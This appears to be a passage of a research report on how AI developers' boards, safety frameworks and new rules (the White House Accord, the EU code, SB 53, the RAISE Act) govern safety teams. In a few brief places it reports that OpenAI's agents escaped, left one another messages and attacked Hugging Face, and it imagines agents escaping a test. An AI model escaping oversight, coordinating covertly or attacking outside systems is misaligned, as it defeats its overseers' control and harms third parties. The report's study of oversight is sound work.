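Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand documents from the other. Unless the two sides settle first, those documents might show when the SSC first heard about the escaped agents and whether anyone asked it about the July reorganisation.

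## How do other AI developers divide the work, and what do new rules ask of boards?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other member of staff decide whether a release goes ahead, and the board usually hears about it afterwards. The safety frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were much less clear about the board's role when researchers compared them in 2025. New rules in Europe and the United States, and an accord that six companies signed with the White House, mostly call for directors to receive reports on safety. None of them requires the board's consent before a chief executive replaces the head of safety.

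### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary safety framework. The version discussed here, which took effect in July, makes one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying it out. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, makes sure the policy has enough resources and receives reports of possible breaches. The policy does not specify who appoints the officer, whom the officer reports to or who can remove them.

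In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. This raises the same objection as putting safety under a head of research, because a chief science officer also wants the next model to succeed. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, could not tell from the previous version of the policy whether the officer was meant to make risky decisions or to challenge the people who make them. Under the current version, the officer and the chief executive approve these decisions jointly, so the officer cannot challenge them independently.

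Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and whether the benefits justify them. Its experts draft the report and other employees criticise it. The chief executive and the officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with any development or deployment that depends on it. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors.

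The board and the trust need to approve a Risk Report only when the decision relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. For example, if Anthropic found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but wanted to release it because a competitor's model offered the same help, the directors and trustees would have to agree. If the chief executive and the officer concluded instead that Anthropic's safeguards made the model safe enough in absolute terms, they could decide alone. The two executives therefore have a lot of influence over whether the directors get a vote.

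The approval rule also applies to Risk Reports, which do not come out with each new model. When Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis, but the policy does not expressly require the board to approve this analysis.

The board is better informed about staff complaints. Employees can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, either to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one director must be able to receive it. Management updates the board every quarter on all such reports, including those it found baseless, and must tell the board promptly about any proven breach that creates a serious safety risk.

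This is arrangement 2 with a few elements of arrangement 3. Directors hear about safety regularly and sometimes hear from employees directly, but the policy gives them no say in who holds the officer's post or where the safety teams are placed in the company.

### What the 2026 rewrite changed

Anthropic's earlier policies implied that the company would stop developing or deploying a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. It dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The company argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead, and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, or if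 all its main competitors can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign of danger, and breaking a promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny. But they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy let the company relax its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones. It also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

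They were less satisfied with how the company checks itself. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from the public reports. It must seek an outside review only if a model could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public report omits important information. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers. If the trust uses those powers, they will address part of the criticism.

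Williams and Freund suggest two further commitments that would be a fairly small burden for Anthropic. It could give the board a veto over the release of any model above a certain level of capability. It could also promise a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its safety goals. That would protect the safety teams' resources, which the OpenAI board's veto over releases could not do for Superalignment.

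The rewrite may have weakened the board's position in a way that got less attention. Stelling and colleagues write that under the previous policy, the trust received the decision to deploy a model, and the evidence behind it, before deployment. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the officer share their decision "promptly" after they approve a Risk Report. Even without a veto, directors and trustees can object in time if they learn of a decision before it takes effect.

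### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. It added its Long-Term Benefit Trust because it wanted a structure that would commit it to safety while still letting it earn profits for investors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust owns one special share, which earns nothing and cannot be sold but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. The reporter Cory Weinberg writes that the trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, hold no Anthropic shares, and often attend board meetings to advise on safety and policy.

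In early October 2026, the trust had not appointed a majority of Anthropic's board. The blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, lists seven seats. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, held two of them, and investors had elected Yasmin Razavi to a third. The trust could fill the other four but had filled only three, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The chief executive breaks ties, so Dario Amodei could have decided the matter if the trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three.

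Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public changes the balance of control again. Its seven founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and each founder will have one vote on how to cast them, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The trust will elect three directors, and the founders and other shareholders will elect three more. The trust will nominate the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent before that person can take or lose the seat. The founders will probably control that committee, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, and Daniela Amodei will sit on it, The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports. On these accounts, the trust can be sure of filling only three of the seven seats.

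This matters most if the trustees lose confidence in the chief executive. They cannot dismiss him directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and would have to work through the directors they elect. Those directors' three votes would not be enough, so they would also need the vote of the seventh director, whom the founders' side had accepted, or of one of the directors whom the founders helped to elect.

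Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", so even trustees with real power might not use it to press for safer models. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, so outsiders cannot check how a large majority of shareholders might dissolve it. A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* also doubted that the trust would be a meaningful check, but more for practical than legal reasons. The commenter thought a public benefit corporation's board could dismiss its chief executive for the public's sake and win in court, even if shareholders lost heavily, as long as it had properly considered their interests.

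The trust affects who judges the chief executive but has no direct power over how he organises safety work. The filing also disclosed a board safety and risk committee made up of Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both, which gives them some independence from the founders. Narasimhan knows an industry that has to prove its products are safe before it sells them, but two part-time directors from outside AI research would need expert advice to question a Risk Report.

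### How twelve safety frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, made the most detailed comparison of developers' safety frameworks. They read the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one as promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

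Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best answer to each question from its competitors would have scored 54%. On governance alone, it would have scored 75%, against a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the governance gap is so wide because companies could adopt the kinds of risk committees and internal auditors that banks and airlines use, but mostly have not. Methods for measuring the risks of a new AI model, by contrast, may not exist yet.

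Two of the criteria concern boards. The first is whether a board committee oversees risk. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90%. Anthropic scored 25%, because its board received reports and approved changes to the policy but had no risk committee at the time. The other nine companies scored 10% or less. The second is whether a body outside the board also provides oversight. Anthropic scored 75% for its trust, Google DeepMind scored 10% and the rest scored zero.

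Naver's framework leaves the final decision to "the board (or the risk management committee)", which is more power than most boards have. But Naver scored 10% overall, the second lowest, and also 10% for how it reports risks to senior managers and the board. Directors who make the final decision without a reliable source of evidence will often accept management's proposal, much as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts.

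Other scores concern the people who supply that evidence. Eight of the twelve frameworks, including OpenAI's, had no executive in charge of risk, and seven did not mention internal audit. Anthropic scored 90% for encouraging employees to speak up. OpenAI scored 25%, because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but contained no promise against retaliation.

These numbers measure what companies promised in writing, so a company with a short framework would score badly even if it were careful, and a careless company could score well by describing committees that rarely meet. The researchers took their criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, so companies that organise risk management differently lose points. Three of that framework's authors also worked on the evaluation, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The one-point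 difference between Anthropic and OpenAI means nothing, but the scoring method is unlikely to explain why most of the frameworks lack risk officers and auditors.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind scored 12% for governance. Its framework referred to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them, so a reader could not tell whether directors or executives would make the decision. The company is part of Alphabet, which complicates reporting from its safety teams to a board. Its head, Demis Hassabis, reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Alphabet's directors also supervise search, advertising and cloud businesses. A head of safety who reported to Hassabis would be two levels below Pichai, the executive whom the board judges.

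Meta scored 15% for governance but did better on releases. Its framework gave fairly clear criteria for going ahead with a model and mentioned a leadership team involved in the decision, but it did not describe a risk officer or a substantial role for the board. For privacy, though, Meta has had something close to arrangement 3 for years. A 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required an independent privacy committee of directors, which must approve the company's privacy compliance officers and alone can remove them. Meta therefore already has experience with the kind of protection that a head of safety would need under arrangement 3.

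xAI, which now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, scored 16%. Its rules on when to release a model were vague, and it scored nothing for reporting risks to senior managers or the board. It did promise to protect employees who report breaches, including to government agencies. Its framework became weaker during 2025. A draft from February said what the company "would" do in many places where the August version had "may", and the final version left out a commitment to let outside teams test its safeguards. xAI also released its Grok 4 model without the published test results that it had promised.

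The table shows the arrangements in the companies' frameworks as of July 2026 for Anthropic and 2025 for the others, which may have changed their practice since. The information on voting control is more recent, except for Alphabet's figure, which is for 2025.

| Developer | Head of safety in the framework | Who decides on release | What the board sees | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
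| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer, with no superior specified | Chief executive and the officer | Risk Reports after approval, and quarterly updates on staff complaints | Founders will hold 50.1% of general votes, and the trust elects some directors |
| Google DeepMind | No executive risk officer | Governance bodies that the framework does not name | Not clearly specified | Alphabet's two founders, with just over half |
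| Meta | No executive risk officer | Senior leaders | Not clearly specified | Mark Zuckerberg, with more than half |
| xAI | No executive risk officer | Not clearly specified | No formal reports described | Elon Musk has extra votes at SpaceX |

The last column is a problem for the view that the chief executive should decide the structure, because that view relies on the board being able to dismiss a chief executive who does badly. Zuckerberg owns less than 15% of Meta's shares but controls most of its votes, as Weinberg notes, so he could replace directors who tried to dismiss him. Musk's extra votes give him similar protection. Alphabet is different because its chief executive, Pichai, is not a founder, and the founders could support the directors against him. Where a chief executive controls the votes, he could also replace directors who used new powers over safety, so those powers would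 be weak and rules from outside the company would matter more.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Pichai, Zuckerberg, Musk, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirement, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

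The accord has four layers, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that problems are fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check the same things. An independent committee of the board will "oversee and receive reports from" the teams that run the controls and from the auditors, and will ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

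The last layer goes slightly beyond arrangement 2, because the committee hears directly from the teams and auditors. A chief executive who signed the accord would find it hard to justify being the directors' only source of information on safety. But the accord does not give the committee a veto over releases, a say in the safety budget or any power over who leads the teams. A company could put both the safety team and the internal checkers under its head of research and still comply with the accord's wording, as long as both reported to the committee.

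The accord leaves important details to the companies. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not set up a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. A company that picks its own auditor and decides what the auditor may see can make the audit strict or very easy. Independence is also a weak guarantee at a company where one person has enough votes to elect the directors.

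At least two of the signatories have a committee that might qualify. Anthropic has a safety and risk committee, though The Standard does not connect it with the accord. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is older than the accord and belongs to the nonprofit parent's board, so OpenAI could argue about whether it counts as a committee of "the board". Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia must have independent audit committees because they are listed in the United States. They could give those committees this task, but directors chosen to examine accounts may know little about testing AI models.

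### The European code

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. A developer can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice and following it. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still meet the duties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine developers that breach them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

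Under that chapter's eighth commitment, companies assign responsibility for four tasks: overseeing how the company manages the most serious risks, owning those risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. The code describes one arrangement that regulators will presume to be sufficient. A board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees risk management. Executives such as the head of research own the risks their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not also be responsible for research or product development. Internal auditors or their equivalent report on whether these arrangements work.

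This is the only one of the new rules that deals directly with moving the safety team under the head of research. The head of research can be responsible for the risk of a new model and employ the engineers who build its safeguards. But if the same person is also the executive who monitors that risk, the company loses the presumption and has to persuade regulators that its own arrangement is just as good. This issue would arise at OpenAI if its vice president of research and safety were the executive responsible for monitoring, but OpenAI may have given that task to someone else.

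The code also calls for boards and executives to oversee whether the people with these tasks have enough staff, money, information and computing power. It does not call for the board to choose the monitoring executive or approve their removal. It therefore falls between arrangements 2 and 3, and is closer to the Federal Reserve's guidance for bank boards than to the Basel principles.

### California and New York

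California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company does so. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that published a plan for its chief executive to run safety alone could comply, but it would have to defend that plan in public.

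The law is more specific about employees' warnings. Large developers must let employees who work on catastrophic risks report dangers or violations anonymously, and must send monthly updates on the investigation to each employee who makes a report. The company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. Chief executives at these companies therefore cannot lawfully keep such warnings from the board.

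An employee can use the channel only if they believe that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. A tester who thinks a reorganisation will slowly make testing worse may not be able to show either. Warnings may also arrive too late, since three months is a long time in AI development. OpenAI's agents started leaving one another messages in May 2026 and attacked Hugging Face in July, so a warning sent in May might have reached the directors after the attack.

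A company's voluntary promises may also fall outside the law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* states that the company handles its legal duties in a separate compliance framework. Unless that framework contains the same promises, the state may be unable to fine Anthropic for failing to brief the trust or to get the board's approval for a Risk Report. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust.

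New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. State legislators amended it to follow California's approach, so it too requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and largely lets them decide how to divide the work between the board and the chief executive.

| Rule | Binding? | What it asks of directors | Effect on structure | Closest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
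| White House Accord | No | An independent committee receives reports and ensures that problems are fixed | Requires an internal checking team but not a place for it | 2, with the direct reports of 3 |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a way to meet binding duties | A committee or other independent body oversees risk management | The executive who monitors risk should not also run research or products | Between 2 and 3 |
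| California's SB 53 | Yes | Directors receive employees' warnings every quarter | The company publishes and follows its own governance practices | 2 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Little that is specific to directors | Mostly left to the company | 1 or 2 |

The state laws may affect directors most through Delaware's duty of oversight, which is easier to enforce when a company has broken the law. A developer that ignores its published framework now breaks California law. Its directors will also have received employees' warnings in writing, and shareholders can still ask to inspect formal records of this kind. Directors who did nothing after reading a warning that the company was skipping its own safety tests would be in a much worse legal position than directors who had never seen it.

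## What can a board do short of running the safety organisation itself?

A board can protect safety work by approving a few decisions in advance and making sure it hears from the people who test the models. The new rules mostly call for directors to receive reports, but a board can do more. These tools already exist, mainly for internal auditors and bank risk officers. Management could make any of them useless while obeying the wording, so the details of each tool matter more than how many a board adopts.

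### Appointing and removing the head of safety

The most direct protection is to require the board's consent before the chief executive appoints or removes the head of safety. The FRC's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024), non-binding advice from the regulator responsible for Britain's governance code, recommends a similar check for internal audit, with the audit committee approving the appointment of the head of internal audit. The head of internal audit often reports mainly to the committee's chair, and to the chief executive only on administrative matters.

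This consent rule may force a chief executive to keep working with someone they no longer trust. Directors also have to judge whether a proposed dismissal is punishment for reporting bad news or a fair response to poor work, and they will usually hear the chief executive's account first.

A chief executive who cannot dismiss the head of safety can still weaken the position. The chief executive might halve the head's team or impose a new superior, and the head might then resign, which needs nobody's consent. The Basel Committee addresses some of this by calling for a bank's board to approve "other changes" to the chief risk officer's post as well as dismissal. An AI company could define removal to include demotion, a new superior or the loss of the testing team. A board committee could also speak privately with any head of safety who resigns. The board could limit acting appointments to sixty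 days so that the chief executive cannot avoid a vote by never proposing a permanent head.

Protecting the head of safety does not protect the staff. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, wrote that he learned in a meeting with the head of safety that the company no longer trusted him. He said OpenAI blamed the way he had communicated with METR, the outside group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, but gave no details and put nothing in writing (*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, The Indian Express, 2026). OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. A committee could require written reasons and evidence before management dismisses anyone who tests models or advises on release. This would delay a justified dismissal by a few days, but the company could suspend the person's access in the meantime.

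### A protected budget

*Five Things Directors Should Know When Working With the Internal Audit Function*, from NACD, an American directors' association, advises audit committees to approve the internal audit plan and budget at least once a year and to make sure the head of audit can pay for outside specialists. According to Brook's *GIAS* (2024), the international standards for internal auditors also have the board approve a resource plan and help the auditors get unrestricted access to records and staff.

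A safety team with a generous budget may still have too little computing power to run its tests, or may receive the finished model too late. A useful minimum might be forty testers, a fixed amount of computing time, and three weeks with the final version of each major model.

Ordinary budget approval would miss many cuts to safety work. The *Schedule of Matters Reserved for the Board* (2024) of GBG, a British identity verification company, reserves annual budgets "and any material changes to them" for the directors. If an AI company with the same rule halved its safety testing team and spent the savings on training models, its total research budget would stay the same, and the chief executive could reasonably conclude there was no material change to report. Safety testing therefore needs its own line in the budget.

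Nobody knows how many testers a frontier model needs, so directors would have little basis for setting a minimum number. The company might also pay people to run tests that software could run better. Management could meet the minimum on paper by relabelling staff who filter spam as safety staff. Directors can make this harder by listing the activities that count and asking each quarter what the testers actually received.

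### Hearing from safety staff

The FRC advises audit committees to meet the internal and external auditors without management at least once a year. It expects formal meetings to be too few, so it also advises the committee's chair to keep in touch with the main people between meetings. Mitie's *Schedule of matters reserved for the Board* (2025) lets the British facilities company's directors ask any employee to attend a board meeting.

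Private meetings are of little use if staff are afraid to speak. Schuett and colleagues consider making an ethics board a contact point for whistleblowers. They think this can work only if employees trust the board and know it is committed to protecting them, and if at least one member has relevant experience. They warn that a badly handled channel could easily make things worse. Jasmine Wang, who was dismissed with Korbak, wrote that colleagues who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns, but staff who believe Wang may stay silent even if OpenAI is right.

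Routine meetings give staff some protection. If the committee chooses eight testers to talk to every quarter, attending a meeting does not mark anyone as a complainer. If management makes the choice, it may pick staff who have few complaints. Directors will also hear personal grievances and one-sided accounts, so they should check what they hear with management, without revealing who said it.

A board can make the chief executive responsible for telling it about objections. The FRC expects chief executives to tell directors what senior managers think and, before a final decision, to explain "in a balanced way any divergence of view". If the head of safety wanted two more weeks of tests and the head of research did not, the directors would hear both positions before the release. Under Anthropic's policy, directors receive staff criticism of a Risk Report, but usually after the executives have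 decided.

A chief executive can weaken the duty by pressing people to agree before a meeting, or by describing a serious objection as "some discussion". Letting the person who objected send the committee half a page that nobody else may edit would make this harder. Directors also need to limit what reaches them. Schuett warns that boards can suffer "assurance fatigue" when they receive reports from many uncoordinated sources. The duty could therefore cover only objections to a release, a weaker test or a cut in testing staff.

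### The committee's own staff and time

The FRC advises companies to pay for independent professional advice when directors need it. Under its guidance, the company secretary, who organises the board's work, reports to the chair on governance even if they report to the chief executive on other matters. The board's pay committee sets the secretary's pay. A safety committee could employ two or three permanent analysts on similar terms. They would read the original test results, sit in on testers' meetings and help directors decide what to ask.

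These analysts would cost little compared with training a frontier model, but more people would see the company's most sensitive research. They might also become a second safety department that testers have to satisfy. Management could make them ineffective by giving them summaries instead of test records, or by taking months to clear them for secure systems. The committee can prevent this by insisting that its analysts have the same access as the head of safety.

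Outside assessors can do some of this work. OpenAI said in October 2026, in a statement carried by Financial Express, that it was finalising contracts with safety assessors and was committed to embedding them. An assessor has a reason to please whoever can end the contract, so a committee that wants independent answers should choose at least one assessor itself.

All these tools take directors' time. Suppose a committee of three holds eight meetings a year, and each director spends a day preparing for each meeting and a day attending it. That comes to 48 working days. If each director also spends a day every quarter talking to testers, the total rises to 60 days, or 20 per director. A director with one or two other posts could manage this, but would have little time left for an emergency. The FRC therefore advises companies to tell new directors how much time they expect and to warn them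 that a crisis may require more.

More meeting time does little for a committee whose members lack expertise. Silicon Valley Bank failed even though its risk committee met often, and Stulz and colleagues' results favour committees with expert members. This is weak evidence about AI companies, but it suggests that a board should choose directors who can follow a test report before it adds more meetings. The FRC gives similar advice on sustainability committees, which may invite outside experts but should not depend on them entirely.

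### Safety targets in executives' pay

A board can make part of an executive's bonus depend on safety. The FRC suggests that a risk committee might advise the pay committee on how much weight to give risk in executives' bonuses, and on when to take back money already paid.

A safety bonus may mean little to a founder who is chief executive. Suppose the founder can earn a $2 million bonus and owns shares worth $5 billion. If an early launch raises the share price by 1%, the shares gain $50 million, or 25 times the bonus. The bonus would matter more to a head of research who owns few shares.

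Choosing a safety target for executives' bonuses is also difficult. An executive whose bonus depends on having few incidents gains if nobody looks for them. BP's falling injury rate also misled its managers about the danger of explosions. A committee could instead base the bonus on whether testers completed the planned tests before launch and how quickly engineers fixed the faults. Executives might respond by planning easier tests, so the committee would need its own advice on whether the tests were hard enough. It may be simpler to remove the incentive to neglect safety, by paying no bonus for meeting a launch date to anyone who can overrule the testers.

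### Decisions reserved for the board

The FRC recommends a formal list of decisions that only the board can make, so that everyone knows who is responsible. At Sanderson Design Group, which makes wallpaper and fabrics, *Matters reserved for the board* (2024) requires the directors to approve the health and safety policy. An AI company could also require board approval for reorganising its safety function. That would go further than the usual advice, because the FRC expects management to set up reporting lines "with board oversight". Like the consent rights of a German supervisory board, it would let the directors refuse a change without designing one themselves.

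Vague wording would cause disputes. OpenAI denied having disbanded its preparedness team, so in August 2026 Constantin had to separate what had changed from what was in dispute (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). A rule that the board must approve "closing a safety team" could lead to the same argument inside a company. A rule based on facts that anyone can check would be easier to apply. Such facts include who the testers report to, how many there are and how much computing time they get. The chief executive might need the board's consent to change the testers' superior, or to cut their number or computing time by more than 10%.

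The board also has to choose the period over which it measures a cut. If the 10% limit applied to each quarter separately, the chief executive could cut 9% of the testers each quarter and remove 31% of them in a year without asking anyone. A limit on the total cut over any twelve months would prevent this.

### One reorganisation under four arrangements

Suppose an AI company plans to release a model on 1 June, and its forty testers expect to spend the eight weeks before then testing it. On 6 April the chief executive decides to put the safety team under the head of research and move twenty testers to other work. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported a reorganisation in July 2026 that resembles the first change, but the staff cut is invented. The board meets six times a year, as Mitie's normally does, and its next meeting is on 25 May.

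| Arrangement | When directors learn of it | Who can object |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chief executive decides | Perhaps never | Testers can complain to the executives who made the change |
| 2. Board reviews | 25 May, if management reports it | Directors can question the change but not reverse it |
| 3. Board holds set powers | 6 April, before it takes effect | The head of safety can object in writing, and the committee can refuse consent |
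| 4. Board directs | Before it takes effect, because only they can order it | Executives and safety staff can advise, but the board decides |

The date matters most in arrangement 2. The testers had planned 320 weeks of work (forty people for eight weeks). By 25 May the remaining twenty have done 140. If the directors persuade the chief executive to bring everyone back that day, the total reaches 180 by 1 June, and the rest would take all forty testers another three and a half weeks. The directors could insist on that delay if they had a veto over releases. Otherwise they could only press for it or dismiss the chief executive a week before a launch.

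Suppose that in arrangement 3 the committee has ten days to answer, and uses them to read the head of safety's opinion and talk to some testers. All forty keep working while it decides. The committee can also decide on the two changes separately, for example by approving the move to research but refusing the staff cut until after the release.

The chief executive may be right that the reorganisation improves safety. Testers might see the model a month earlier if they worked inside the research department, and new software might let twenty people do the work of forty. The company gets these benefits at once under arrangements 1 and 2, and within ten days under arrangement 3 if the committee agrees. If the committee wrongly refuses the staff cut, the company pays twenty unnecessary testers until June, whereas wrongly approving it after ten days loses about 130 of the planned 320 weeks of testing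 on a model the company may be unable to take back. A committee that is unsure should therefore refuse the cut.

The reporting line needs a different answer, because if the committee wrongly refused the move, the testers could lose a month with the model and the release could be less safe. The committee could approve the move for a trial period and let the testers keep their own manager and direct access to the directors. Under arrangement 4, the board might never think of the change, since directors do not see the daily friction that prompted it. The chief executive could suggest it, but has less reason to look for improvements in a department that somebody else directs.

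### Emergencies and blame

Reserving decisions for the board could do real damage in an emergency. Suppose the company's agents escape from a test on a Saturday night. The chief executive wants to move every tester to the investigation, put one person in charge of both research and safety, and suspend a head of safety who ignored the warnings. If these steps need the board's consent, the agents may do more harm while the directors find a time to meet.

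One option is to let the chief executive make emergency changes before the committee approves them. A change could take effect at once if the chief executive told the committee within 24 hours, and would end after fourteen days unless the committee confirmed it. Directors can also meet quickly if the rules allow it. At Mitie, the chair can call extra meetings, and a meeting is valid with only two directors on the telephone.

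A chief executive might abuse this exception by treating a competitor's launch as an emergency. The board could discourage this by forbidding model releases while an unconfirmed change is in force. The ban would not interfere with stopping escaped agents, since that does not require launching a product.

The committee should also review each emergency change afterwards. The FRC suggests that boards look back at how they made a significant decision and, where relevant, whether it was a good one. If the chief executive uses the exception four times in a year, the list of reserved decisions may be too long, or the chief executive may be avoiding the committee.

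Ordinary requests need a time limit too, or directors could block a change by doing nothing. The board has to decide in advance what happens if the committee misses its deadline. A change that only affects a reporting line could go ahead, because the company can reverse it later. A cut in testing shortly before a release should wait for the committee's answer.

The problem of blame is harder to solve. The FRC warns audit committees not to do work that belongs to management or the auditors, because this could undermine the responsibility that management and the auditors have for it. Suppose a committee refuses to let the chief executive merge two safety teams, and both teams miss a danger because each thought the other was checking for it. The chief executive and the directors could then blame each other.

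It would help if the minutes clearly recorded the chief executive's warning and the directors' reasons for refusing a change. The directors would then have to answer for the refusal, and the chief executive for how well the teams worked afterwards. Responsibility would still be somewhat blurred. A company can avoid that by leaving every decision about structure to the chief executive, but then one person can halve the testing team without asking anyone.

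### When the board should take over for a time

The FRC warns audit committees against doing other people's work, but says they must intervene if something in their area may be "seriously amiss". For a safety committee, grounds for intervening could include a serious incident that management cannot explain, or evidence that the chief executive hid test results or punished people for reporting them. A long vacancy in the top safety job might also justify stepping in.

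The chair may be reluctant to start an intervention. The FRC suggests that boards agree in advance when the senior independent director, who acts as a counterweight to the chair, might step in. Its examples include a chair who is particularly close to the chief executive, and decisions made without the full board's approval.

The board could put the safety function under its committee for ninety days. The committee should appoint one full-time person, perhaps an experienced outsider, to run it, because staff might not know whom to obey if several part-time directors gave them instructions. That person would need control over the safety staff's pay, computing power and access to models. Otherwise the staff would still depend on the chief executive for them.

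The directors should decide at the start what will end the arrangement, such as a permanent head of safety in post and working monitors on every test. They should ask an outside reviewer to confirm that these conditions have been met, since they would otherwise be judging their own work. Any extension should require a new vote.

After an accident, a board that trusts its executives may not need to run the safety organisation itself. It can choose a new structure and leave them to run it, as Boeing's board did. If the chief executive is the problem, taking temporary control of the safety organisation gives the directors time to establish the facts and look for a successor. This is a poor permanent solution, because the chief executive would still control training, launch dates and most of what the directors hear about the rest of the company. Directors who still cannot trust the chief executive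 with safety after ninety days should dismiss them. But a chief executive who controls the shareholders' votes may remove the directors first.
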